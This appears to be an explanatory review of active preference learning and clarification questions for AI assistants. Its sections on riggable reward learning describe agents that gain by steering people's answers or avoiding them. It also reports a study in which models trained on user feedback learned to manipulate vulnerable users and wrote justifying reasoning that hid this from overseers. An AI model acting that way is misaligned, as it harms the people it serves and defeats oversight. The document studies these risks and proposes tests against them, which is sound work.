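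The timing of a change matters because an active learner bases each question on earlier answers. In one setting, the simulated person first weighed all the features, then switched to using only the most important one. With five features and a switch after ten questions, the Bayesian rule was ahead of random selection again within ten more. With ten features and a switch after 20 or 30 questions, it did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse, up to the limit of 50 questions. All the methods kept fitting the old answers alongside the new ones. Keswani and colleagues suggest that a learner that gave old answers less weight might recover sooner, but they did not test one.

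The contrast between the two kinds of noise is partly due to scale. Features ran from 1 to 10, so large differences between the options multiplied the variation in the weights. At the same noise setting, varying weights disturbed the difference in scores about four times as much as noise added directly to it. The simulations therefore don't show that varying weights are worse for active learning than an equal amount of ordinary noise.

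Real people seem to show a mixture of these problems. They waver most over close pairs, which is the favourable kind of noise, but the models fitted to their answers also change between sessions. A designer with four or five well-chosen features has good reason to try Bayesian questions. The case is weaker with ten features and people who are new to the problem.

### Whether a question reveals a judgement or helps to form it

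A person who changes their answer may have made a slip, or may have had no settled view until asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. People choose differently when told of a 90 per cent survival rate than when told of a 10 per cent death rate, and the order of information can change a judgement. In Philip Converse's classic work on political opinion, many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same question months apart.

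Most of this evidence does not come from moral comparisons. The closest moral evidence concerns dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. According to Boerstler and colleagues, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 8 to 20 per cent of participants reversed their judgement in these dilemmas. This shows that some participants' judgements were unstable, but not that earlier questions caused the reversals.

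In the 2025 kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have still been forming their judgements by working out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide, or they may have been tired and saving effort, in which case their earlier answers are. It isn't possible to tell which from their choices alone.

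Order effects are a particular problem for an active learner. If everyone answers random pairs in a random order, these effects partly average out across people. An active learner instead uses each person's first answers to choose the next questions. If an early comparison makes dependants seem important, the learner may ask more about them, which keeps them in the person's mind. The argument that a Bayesian learner can ignore how it chose its questions also fails here, because it assumes that an answer depends only on the current question and the person's weights.

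### When people cannot decide

Many comparisons force people to choose, even if they are undecided. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) re-examined 20 interviews from an earlier kidney study and found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or hedging, in 18 of them. Indecision is probably less common in ordinary surveys, because the researchers had expected all three comparisons in each interview to be difficult (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025).

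Flanigan and Si simulated people with five weighted priorities who had to choose even when undecided. Some tossed a coin, some fell back on their most important priority, and some favoured the candidate most like themselves. Each habit distorted the learned weights. On average, the resulting decisions lost at most 2.6 per cent of the available benefit, but in the worst cases they lost between 17 and 39 per cent, depending on the habit.

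Allowing an "I can't decide" answer avoided this distortion and also sped up learning in most settings. An undecided answer can show that a pair lies close to the boundary, whereas a choice shows only which side it lies on. In one setting, a learner that used undecided answers had almost exact weights after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.16 with forced choices and 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers. But the simulated people reported their indecision honestly, while real people might use the option to avoid thinking.

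Some values don't show up in paired comparisons. Suppose a person mainly wants two groups to receive equal numbers of kidneys, and has a slight preference for their own relatives. When they compare two patients, their concern for equality doesn't favour either one, because the more equal choice depends on who gets the other kidneys. Their answers reveal only the preference for relatives, so the learner recommends a policy that always favours relatives. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such comparisons can recover the weight a person gives to a value like equality between groups. The designer has to ask about whole policies, or ask people directly what they care about.

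### Tests with people

The most direct test with people is still a 2023 experiment by Johnston and colleagues, who asked 193 online workers to compare policies for allocating intensive-care beds to Covid patients. The 25 policies were described by figures such as survival rates by age group. Each person answered ten questions chosen by the active method and ten chosen at random, and half answered the active questions first. The active method chose questions to improve the worst-case score of the policy it would recommend. Each person then compared the policies recommended from their two sets of answers.

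Of the 155 people who preferred one of the two policies, 94 chose the one from the active questions and 61 the one from the random questions. The paper describes this as a 21 per cent advantage, which is the difference of 33 people divided by 155. The result is unlikely to be chance, but it rests on a single final answer from each person, and the researchers didn't check whether people would give the same answer again. They found no sign that the order of the two blocks affected which method won, but order could still have affected individual answers or had a similar effect on both methods.

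No later experiment appears to have compared active with random questions about people's moral preferences, but newer studies cover related problems. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tested a method for personalising text and images on 960 people and found that the gains seen in simulations carried over. However, its random condition appears to have picked the output at random, not the questions. In *CRED* (2026), people answered six questions per task about how a robot should behave. On the navigation task, the learned rewards had a median correlation of 0.78 with the true ones, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for two other query methods, and people found the questions easier. These results make it more plausible that well-chosen questions work with people, but neither study involved moral preferences.

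### Safeguards

Repeating questions shows how stable people's answers are. The repeats should appear on another day, with the options and features in a new order so that people are less likely to recognise them. They should include both easy and hard questions, because a changed answer suggests inattention if the question was easy but may just reflect a close call if it was hard. Ten repeated pairs give only a rough estimate of one person's consistency. Someone whose two answers differ a fifth of the time could easily change anywhere from none to four of the ten. With 50 people, the average rate of change is accurate to within about two or three percentage points.

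The stability figure also limits how accurate the model can be. If people give their usual answer to a kind of question 86 per cent of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will be right only 86 per cent of the time.

Removing inconsistent raters can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of judgements about harmful prompts, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 per cent of the prompts. A designer who filters raters should report the results with and without those raters.

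Random questions test the model fairly, and they work best when spread over the whole session. If a model fitted to the early answers predicts early random questions well but late ones badly, the person's preferences or effort have probably changed. With 60 questions, a reasonable split would be 40 chosen pairs, 12 random pairs and 8 repeats. At least half the repeats should come from the random pairs, since chosen pairs tend to be close calls and would make people look less stable than they are. To test for order effects, the designer can randomly split the participants into two halves, give each half different opening questions, and compare the weights learned for each.

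The designer should also fit more than one class of model. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that passes each feature through a learned rule, then combines the results with a fixed rule such as Bradley–Terry. The model matched or beat earlier ones on kidney-allocation choices. A designer can compare such a model with a linear one and a small decision tree on the random questions. If the models do equally well there but disagree about other pairs, those pairs are good ones to ask about next.

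If the checks indicate that a person's answers changed partway through, the designer can show the person two conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by and why. Their reason may reveal a feature that the model left out.

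## When the choice of question can change the goal being learned

In the kidney studies, the learner gained nothing from people answering one way rather than another. But if an agent learns its goal from the answers and is then rewarded according to that goal, it may earn the most reward by asking whichever question will leave it with an easy goal.

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who takes up whatever career the first parent they ask recommends. The child's goal is a reward function, which gives every outcome a score. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child scores 10 if the goal turns out to be banking and 1 if it turns out to be medicine. Whether it matters which parent the child asks depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

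| The child's prior | Average reward from asking the mother | Average reward from asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent independently favours either career with equal probability | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

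### Two properties of a learning process

A process is uninfluenceable if answers only reveal a goal that facts about the world have already settled. Let $\mu$ be a possible world, $h$ the full record of actions and answers, and $P(R \mid \mu)$ the probability that $R$ is the right goal in that world. For every goal and every record, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

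The record affects the learned goal only by changing how probable each world is. If the parents agree, there are two possible worlds, each with its own right career, and either parent can tell the child which one they are in.

If the parents answer independently, no $P(R \mid \mu)$ fits. Consider a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right goal. This world is still possible after her answer, so banking must be the right goal in it. By the same reasoning, if the child asks the father instead, medicine must be the right goal in this world. Both can't be true, so the goal in this world depends on which parent the child asks.

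A process is unriggable if the average learned goal is the same whatever the agent does. Let $\pi$ be a policy, meaning a plan for choosing questions and other actions. From any point in the record, the average

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\,R$$

must be the same for every $\pi$. With independent parents, it is half banking and half medicine whichever parent the child asks. When the child knows that they disagree, it is all banking after asking the mother and all medicine after asking the father.

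Ordinary Bayesian updating has this property. For the two spam filters that started at even odds, the answer "spam" has a probability of 0.6 and raises the probability of filter A to 0.75. The answer "not spam" has a probability of 0.4 and lowers it to 0.125. The average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the starting value. An answer can change the probability, but the average change over the possible answers is always zero. Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable.

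A riggable process can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother lowers the score by one point under either goal. A child who knows that the parents disagree still asks her, because that scores 9 rather than 1, even though asking the father would score one point higher whether the goal is banking or medicine. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse under every goal. They also show that, for any riggable process, the original goals can be replaced with others that would make the agent choose such a policy.

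### Why a constant average is not enough

Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and scores 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and scores 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can press a button that swaps the goals but not the sides. "White wins" has an even chance of becoming its goal whether or not it presses the button, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent scores when its own side loses, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so an agent that maximises its expected reward presses the button.

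This doesn't show up in the average because the button changes the goal in opposite directions after heads and after tails. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with treatment effects in statistics, in which an unriggable process is like a treatment with no effect on average and an uninfluenceable one is like a treatment with no effect on any individual.

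Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a different set of worlds, that has the same probabilities of observations and the same average goal after every record, so the same behaviour is optimal for both. The blog post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the career and speaks through whichever parent the child asks. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the child hears the same answers with the same probabilities as from two independent parents, but the goal is now determined by a fact about the world, the ghost's opinion.

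This theorem offers less protection than it seems to, because the chess example can also be rewritten as an uninfluenceable process. Suppose a hidden fact settles in advance whether the goal is a white win or a black win, and the button decides only which side the agent plays. All the probabilities stay the same, and the agent still presses the button and loses on purpose. The designer has to check that the fact that determines the answers is the one the agent is supposed to learn.

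The case of the independent parents is also fragile. If the child finds the mother's diary and now thinks she is 90 per cent likely to say banker, asking her is worth 9.1 on average while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the process has become riggable. Finding the ghost's diary would not cause this problem, because it would change the expected answer from both parents equally.

### What simulated agents did

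Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with money just north of the start and a stethoscope just south. An agent could ask the father, one step away, or the mother, two steps away, whether its goal was banking or medicine. Reaching the money scored 10 if the goal was banking, reaching the stethoscope scored 1 if it was medicine, and every step subtracted 0.1. The standard agent gave the two goals equal weight until it asked a parent, then adopted the answer of the first parent it asked. The counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, which the researchers treated as the correct goal.

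| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own learned goal | Standard agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walked to the mother for an answer it could already predict, because banking would become its goal only if it heard the answer. In the second, it avoided both parents, since either would have given it the goal with the lower reward, and went directly to the money. In the third, it asked the father because he was closer, although he disagreed with the mother half the time.

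### The counterfactual remedy

The counterfactual agent's method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$ and defines the right goal in each world as the one the agent would have learned by following it:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h).$$

Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to pursue whatever goal people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what people would have written.

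The correct answer depends heavily on the choice of default policy. If the default in the grid had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been the correct one, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either parent. The agent also has to estimate answers that nobody gave. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) argue in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that it can learn to do this if the answers come from stable causes that work the same way in real and hypothetical cases. They add that an agent might still interrogate people forcefully to find out what they would have said.

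The designer must also define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the remedy makes it harder to correct a mistake later. They also describe an algebraic correction that makes any process unriggable, but it can produce strange goals. In one example, the agent's goal becomes 1.5 times one goal minus 0.5 times another, so it would work against the second.

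### The reply from assistance games

One reply is that the agent should earn reward under the person's actual goal instead of the goal it has learned. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot, which later work calls an assistance game. The game begins by drawing a goal from a prior that both players know. Only the human sees the goal, but both players are rewarded according to it. The goal never changes, and the human's answers and actions are only evidence about it.

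Suppose the right career for a child is equally likely to be banking or medicine. Banking is worth 10 if it is the right career, medicine is worth 1 if it is, and the wrong career is worth nothing. The mother always says "banker", while the father tells the truth. Her answer is equally probable under both goals, so the probability of each stays at one half, and choosing banking is then worth 5 on average. Asking the father and following his answer is worth 5.5 on average. The child now does best by asking him, although he may recommend the career that is worth less.

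Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues say in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that assistance games remove incentives for deceptive behaviour, and they scale the method to about $10^{400}$ possible goals. Their game also draws the goal at the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) likewise assumes that the human knows the goal from the beginning.

The reply also depends on a correct model of how people answer. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent never observes the true goal, so it cannot learn from its data how answers relate to goals, and the designer has to specify that relationship. The usual assumption is that people choose roughly in line with their goals, which does not hold for answers the agent has distorted. An agent that talks someone into an answer could then mistake that answer for a sincere one. Under its own model, the agent has no reason to aim for one answer over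 another, but it would still learn the wrong goal.

A fixed goal can also depend on an answer. For example, a patient may want an operation only if they consent to it. An agent that expects the operation to go well then gains by persuading the patient to consent.

### When the person's goal changes

The more serious objection is that people's goals change. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) relaxes the assumption slightly, with a person who is still learning what they like but whose preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) goes further and lets the agent's actions change the person's goal. Two of its authors, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, also worked on the original assistance game.

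In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he would rate this at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he rates it at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's opinion at the time, the score for influencing him totals 0 after two steps and +100 after three. Scoring every step by his initial opinion protects Bob if he starts out sceptical. But if he already believes the theories, the system will keep him believing them, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

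Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which version of a person's goals should count. One of them, close to the counterfactual remedy, uses the goals the person would have had without the system. This rules out helping someone to improve on those goals, and it can still cause harm. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate being one. He would go on wanting it if nobody intervened, so the system pushes him into it. A stricter rule allows only policies that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing, but for Bob the only such policy is to do nothing. All eight either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be of much use.

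These examples are small and invented, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The unstable moral judgements in the kidney studies also give reason to doubt that the goal is fixed, though they don't show that questions changed anyone's values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, and that designers should therefore measure and govern this influence. An assistance game can include a question's effect on a person in its model, but someone still has to decide which changes count as learning and which as manipulation.

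### Telling a motive from a sampling accident

The filter stuck at a cut-off of 50 gained nothing by missing the scams. Random questions and suitable weights could correct that filter, but they can't restore an opinion that the questioning has changed. Sampling bias and rigging are easy to confuse, and the blog post *rigged reward learning* originally called rigging "bias".

Before the agent runs, an overseer can draw a causal diagram to check whether the agent has an incentive to influence people's answers. Everitt and colleagues show that it has no such incentive if no path in the diagram leads from its actions through those answers to its reward. If there is such a path, the incentive is possible but not certain.

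- **Swap the payoffs.** If medicine paid 10 and banking 1, the child who knew that the parents disagreed would ask the father instead of the mother. A learner that scores questions only by information would ask the same questions as before. An honest learner may also change its questions when the stakes change, so the overseer should look for a shift towards answers that favour the better-paid goal.
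- **Compare the expected goals.** Before each question, the agent can record how probable it expects each goal to be after every question it could ask. These averages should match. For the child with disagreeing parents, the probability of banking is 1 after one question and 0 after the other.
- **Repeat the test on the same simulated person.** The chess agent would pass a comparison of averages, so the overseer also needs to see whether different questions lead to different goals in individual cases. With real people, randomly assigning the questions reveals only average effects.
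- **Look for predictable answers that the agent seeks or avoids.** The agents in the grid paid to hear an answer they could predict, or took care not to hear one. An information score would give such a question zero.

The overseer should run these tests separately on people who are easy to manipulate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were easy to manipulate, a model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no increase in either, and the models tended to write reasoning that justified whatever had earned reward. An overseer who looked only at average behaviour, or relied on the agent's explanation, could therefore miss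 the problem.

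## Deciding what an AI assistant should ask its user

Suppose the inbox owner tells an AI assistant to send the March figures to Alex, and the address book lists two people called Alex, a colleague and a client. The assistant can ask which one the owner means, or it can guess and send the file. Most of the learners described so far only had to decide which question to ask next. An assistant also has to decide whether to ask at all, because a question takes the owner's time and a wrong guess may do harm.

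### Asking or acting

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats the decision about what to ask as a comparison between the expected value of acting now and the expected value of acting after the user answers.

1. List the possible readings of the instruction and give each a probability.
2. Find the action with the highest expected worth under those probabilities.
3. Write some candidate questions, and predict how a user who meant each reading would answer them.
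4. For each possible answer, update the probabilities and find the best action again. Average the worth of these actions over the answers.
5. Ask the question with the highest net value if that value is positive. Otherwise, act.

The net value of a question $q$ is

$$\sum_y p(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b) - c,$$

where $V(b)$ is the expected worth of the best action under the current probabilities $b$, $b_y$ is what those probabilities become after the answer $y$, and $c$ is the cost of asking.

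Suppose the probability that the owner meant the colleague is 0.7, and the probability that the owner meant the client is 0.3. Sending the figures to the right person is worth 10, and sending them to the wrong one is worth −20. If the assistant acts without asking, it should choose the colleague, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If asking carries a penalty of 2 and the owner answers correctly, asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8. The assistant should therefore ask, and the same holds for any penalty below 9, so a rough estimate of the penalty is enough.

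Whether to ask depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. If sending to the wrong recipient were harmless and still worth 5, acting at once would be worth 8.5 and the assistant should not ask. A rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 80 per cent" would treat the two cases alike.

The choice also depends on whether the owner can correct a mistake. Suppose the assistant shows the owner a draft before sending it, and having to correct a wrong draft reduces the value of the result from 10 to 7. Acting first is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1, which is better than asking.

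### Information that changes nothing

The answer about Alex yields 0.88 bits. Suppose the assistant is also unsure which of four equally likely file formats the owner has in mind, though any of them would be acceptable. Asking about the format yields 2 bits, so an assistant that ranked questions by information gain (the mutual information used in BALD) would ask about it first. But the answer would not lead to a better action, so the question's net value is −2.

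If the assistant ranked questions only by how much information their answers give about the recipient, it would put the right question first. That ranking would still not determine when to stop asking, because the answer gives 0.88 bits whether a mistake is worth −20 or 5.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared the two scores using assistants that answered ambiguous factual questions from simulated users. Both versions accounted for message length. With GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain version and another that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold were about as accurate as the value-based version, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, only the value-based version asked for less help in total, counting both questions and corrections.

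### What the language model has to supply

In older preference-learning systems, a designer wrote the hypotheses and the noise model. In an AI assistant, a language model usually supplies both, and either can be wrong.

The model lists the readings and estimates their probabilities. If it is overconfident and gives the colleague a probability of 0.95, acting at once appears to be worth 8.5, so the assistant sends the file without asking, although acting is still really worth 1. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably calibrated in a game of guessing animals but less so for medical diagnoses, where mistakes are more serious.

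The model also has to revise the probabilities after an answer. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) reports that even GPT-4o often proposed hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, and more so as the conversation grew. Its method checks each hypothesis against every past answer, discards those that conflict, and gives the rest equal probability. Equal probabilities suit a guessing game, but in the example they would replace 0.7 and 0.3 with 0.5 each. In the harmless version, the assistant would then value acting at 7.5 instead of 8.5 and ask an unnecessary question.

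Predicted answers are a third source of error. Several earlier methods assumed that each hypothesis allows only one answer to a question. Under that assumption, a question about ice cream would look informative in a conversation about films because its answer is unpredictable, even though it reveals nothing about films.

Finally, the model may have to estimate the value of each action, as in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method. An assistant that underestimates the harm of sending an email to the wrong person will act too soon, even if its probabilities are correct.

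### Experiments on choosing the question

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test with people. GPT-4 questioned participants for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a program should accept. It then predicted their answers to new cases. The study had 388 participants, 20 to 30 for each combination of method and topic.

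Questioning participants led to better predictions about them than having them write instructions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when speed also counted. On article recommendations, open-ended questions did significantly better than both random examples and examples chosen from a pool. On the moral topic, the study was too small to show a significant advantage over written instructions. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing instructions. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Written instructions can therefore omit rules that a concrete example would reveal.

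GPT-4 generated its questions without calculating how much information each was expected to provide. Choudhury and colleagues added this calculation, called expected information gain, and tested the method on 20 Questions with six language models and 100 targets in each of three categories. The table shows how often GPT-4o found the target.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
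| Ask the model for a good question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Split the listed candidates most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Highest information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| The same, without discarding contradictory candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The last row shows how much the method depends on sound probabilities. In two of the three categories, the method without the check did worse than asking the model for a question. Information gain is the right aim in this game because identifying the target is the whole task. In a second test, the method asked simulated users five questions about films, and its recommendations improved by a smaller amount.

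Dong and colleagues tested the full net value on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but did badly when the penalty for each question was high. In one series with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when each question carried a penalty of 0.05. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. With correct probabilities, the method could not do worse on average than acting at once, so its estimates of the answers' value were probably too high.

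In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' second task, a household assistant had to cook while respecting preferences it did not know, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of them and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specially to ask, which satisfied 44 per cent. Part of the gain came from example user profiles in the assistant's prompt. Without them, it satisfied about 50 per cent, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but with an eleventh as many questions.

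Language models simulated the users in all the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on the moral topic. A designer whose assistant asks about moral views therefore needs to test it on people.

### What an interruption costs

The cost $c$ is often a fixed number per question. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each question a cost of 1, plus up to 1 if a language model rates it hard to read and up to 1 if the model rates it not worth asking, for example because the user has already answered it. Two annotators then compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and in 75 per cent of the judgements that were not ties, they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring. The tiredness came from needless questions, and the number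 of words in the questions hardly predicted the judgements.

In simulated customer service, the researchers also limited eight models to one, two or three questions per task. The limits cut the cost by 73, 52 and 36 per cent respectively, while the models kept 86 to 94 per cent of their task score. Those scores overstate how well the limits worked, because the models could get much of the score without asking anything. The limits preserved only 49, 71 and 80 per cent of the improvement that came from asking.

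Some models gain far more from each question than others. On telephone support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A designer should therefore measure how much each model gains per question before setting its limit on questions.

In this study, a gate adapted from Dong and colleagues' method slightly raised the cost and lowered the score compared with allowing unlimited questions. However, the gate weighed the cost against the estimated information gain about the user's needs, so this result is weak evidence about scoring questions by how much their answers would improve the assistant's action.

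### Whether agents ask when they should

Agents that carry out long tasks often start work when they should ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), each coding or database task has several gaps in the information, which the agent discovers only as it works. Models solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide when to ask. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a score that penalised both missed and needless questions made it better at deciding when to ask.

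It makes a large difference which kind of information is missing or vague. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and blurred or removed the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the restrictions on what the agent may do. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column estimates the success rate by replacing each run in which the agent asked a question with the same system's results on the complete instruction.

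| Removed from the instruction | Finished the task | Kept the restrictions | Did both | Did both, if questions had answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 99% | 77% | – |
| Goal | 14% | 93% | 13% | 37% |
| Context | 21% | 92% | 19% | 29% |
| Restrictions | 78% | 5% | 0% | 3% |

If the runs in which agents asked were typical, these gains imply that agents asked in roughly 38 per cent of runs without a goal but only about 4 per cent of runs without restrictions. An agent gets stuck without a goal, but it can finish the job without noticing that restrictions are missing. The zero results partly from scoring agents on rules that nobody told them. It is still a good reason for users to state what is forbidden instead of waiting for the agent to ask.

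Asking late can be nearly as bad as not asking. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at fixed points in over 6,000 runs. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that never learned the goal had a success rate of 0.40, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Learning the goal after 10 per cent of the work raised the rate to 0.78. Learning it after 30 per cent raised the rate only to 0.50, and learning it after 70 per cent did not raise it at all. Information about which data to use was still of some use until about halfway through.

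In 300 further sessions where agents could ask at any time, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 and Claude asked their first question about halfway through on average, which is too late for questions about the goal. These models are about a year old, so the rates may have changed. More reasoning does not necessarily help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked less as their reasoning effort increased. The designer can instead have the agent recalculate the net value of asking before each step that would be hard to undo.

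A test of when an agent asks for clarification should include complete instructions as well as incomplete ones, because otherwise an agent that always asks will look perfect. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes details from some shopping and household tasks and leaves others intact.

### How often deployed assistants stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary of the study by Cosmic, a software company, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 per cent of turns on the most complex tasks, while the user interrupted in 7.1 per cent.

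Claude most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Among user interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections. That figure is the closest the data come to a count of questions Claude should have asked, although asking would not have prevented some of the mistakes. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A deployed assistant does ask questions, and more often on harder work, but these rates don't measure how well it chooses when and what to ask.

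### Readings the model never lists

The owner might mean a third Alex, an accountant whose address is in an old email. If the model did not list that reading, it assigns it a probability of zero and calculates no value for any question about it. Suppose the accountant is the right recipient in one case in ten. A question that offers only the colleague and the client, and always gets one of those two answers, has a value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 2 = 5. Adding "someone else", with a follow-up question that subtracts another 2 when it is needed, raises the value to 7.8.

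In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, the simulated user held back about seven requirements per task, and agents that could ask unlimited questions learned only 31 per cent of them. One version of the agent treated options listed on product pages as if the user had already chosen them, so it blocked questions it should have asked.

To test the assistant's questions, a designer can hide known requirements in test tasks and count how many the assistant uncovers. Once the assistant is in use, the designer can track how often people choose "someone else" or correct the result after answering. For programming, the assistant can also find possible interpretations of a request by generating several programs from it and seeing where they behave differently. This can produce many unnecessary questions, so *CONTRA* (2026) searches broadly for possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary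 ones. With the same language model, it found more of the needed questions than Claude Code did.

### Questions that suggest their answer

Asking "Shall I send it to Alex at work, as usual?" encourages the owner to say yes. Suppose a fifth of the owners who mean the client agree anyway, out of haste. The question is then worth 6.2 instead of 8, and the records show 76 per cent choosing the colleague instead of 70. If the assistant learns from those records, it will suggest the colleague with more confidence next time. This can happen even if the assistant has no incentive to steer the answer.

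The risk is greatest when the assistant writes the options, such as when it offers a choice between approaches. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a project in which a person and coding agents worked to speed up low-level software. Of the 35 structured questions the agents asked the person, 24 included an option to accept the current state or stop. Yet every large improvement followed a question from the person that rejected a supposed limit or directed the agent to another part of the system. This is a single project, but it shows how choosing a convenient option could have ended the work early.

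To check whether the way a question is asked influences the answer, the designer can randomly vary which option comes first, which is the default, and whether the question names a favourite. If 78 per cent choose the colleague when that option comes first and 62 per cent when it comes second, the order is affecting the answers. With 200 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is under five points, so chance would rarely produce a 16-point gap.

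Li and colleagues compared the later judgements of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had only written instructions, and found no shift. However, their groups were small, and opposite shifts can cancel out in an average.

### Logs with answers only from users the assistant asked

An assistant that follows the net-value rule asks when it is unsure, so its log over-represents unclear cases. Suppose 1,000 users ask it to send something to Alex. It asks 200 of them which Alex they mean, and half say a client named Alex. It acts without asking the other 800, of whom a tenth mean the client. The client is the intended recipient in 18 per cent of all requests but 50 per cent of those in the log. An assistant trained on that log would treat some clear requests as unclear.

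The way developers collect logs can add to the problem. *AgentLogs* (2026) notes that an earlier collection of coding sessions required developers to install a logging tool and save its records with their code, which biased the sample towards successful outcomes.

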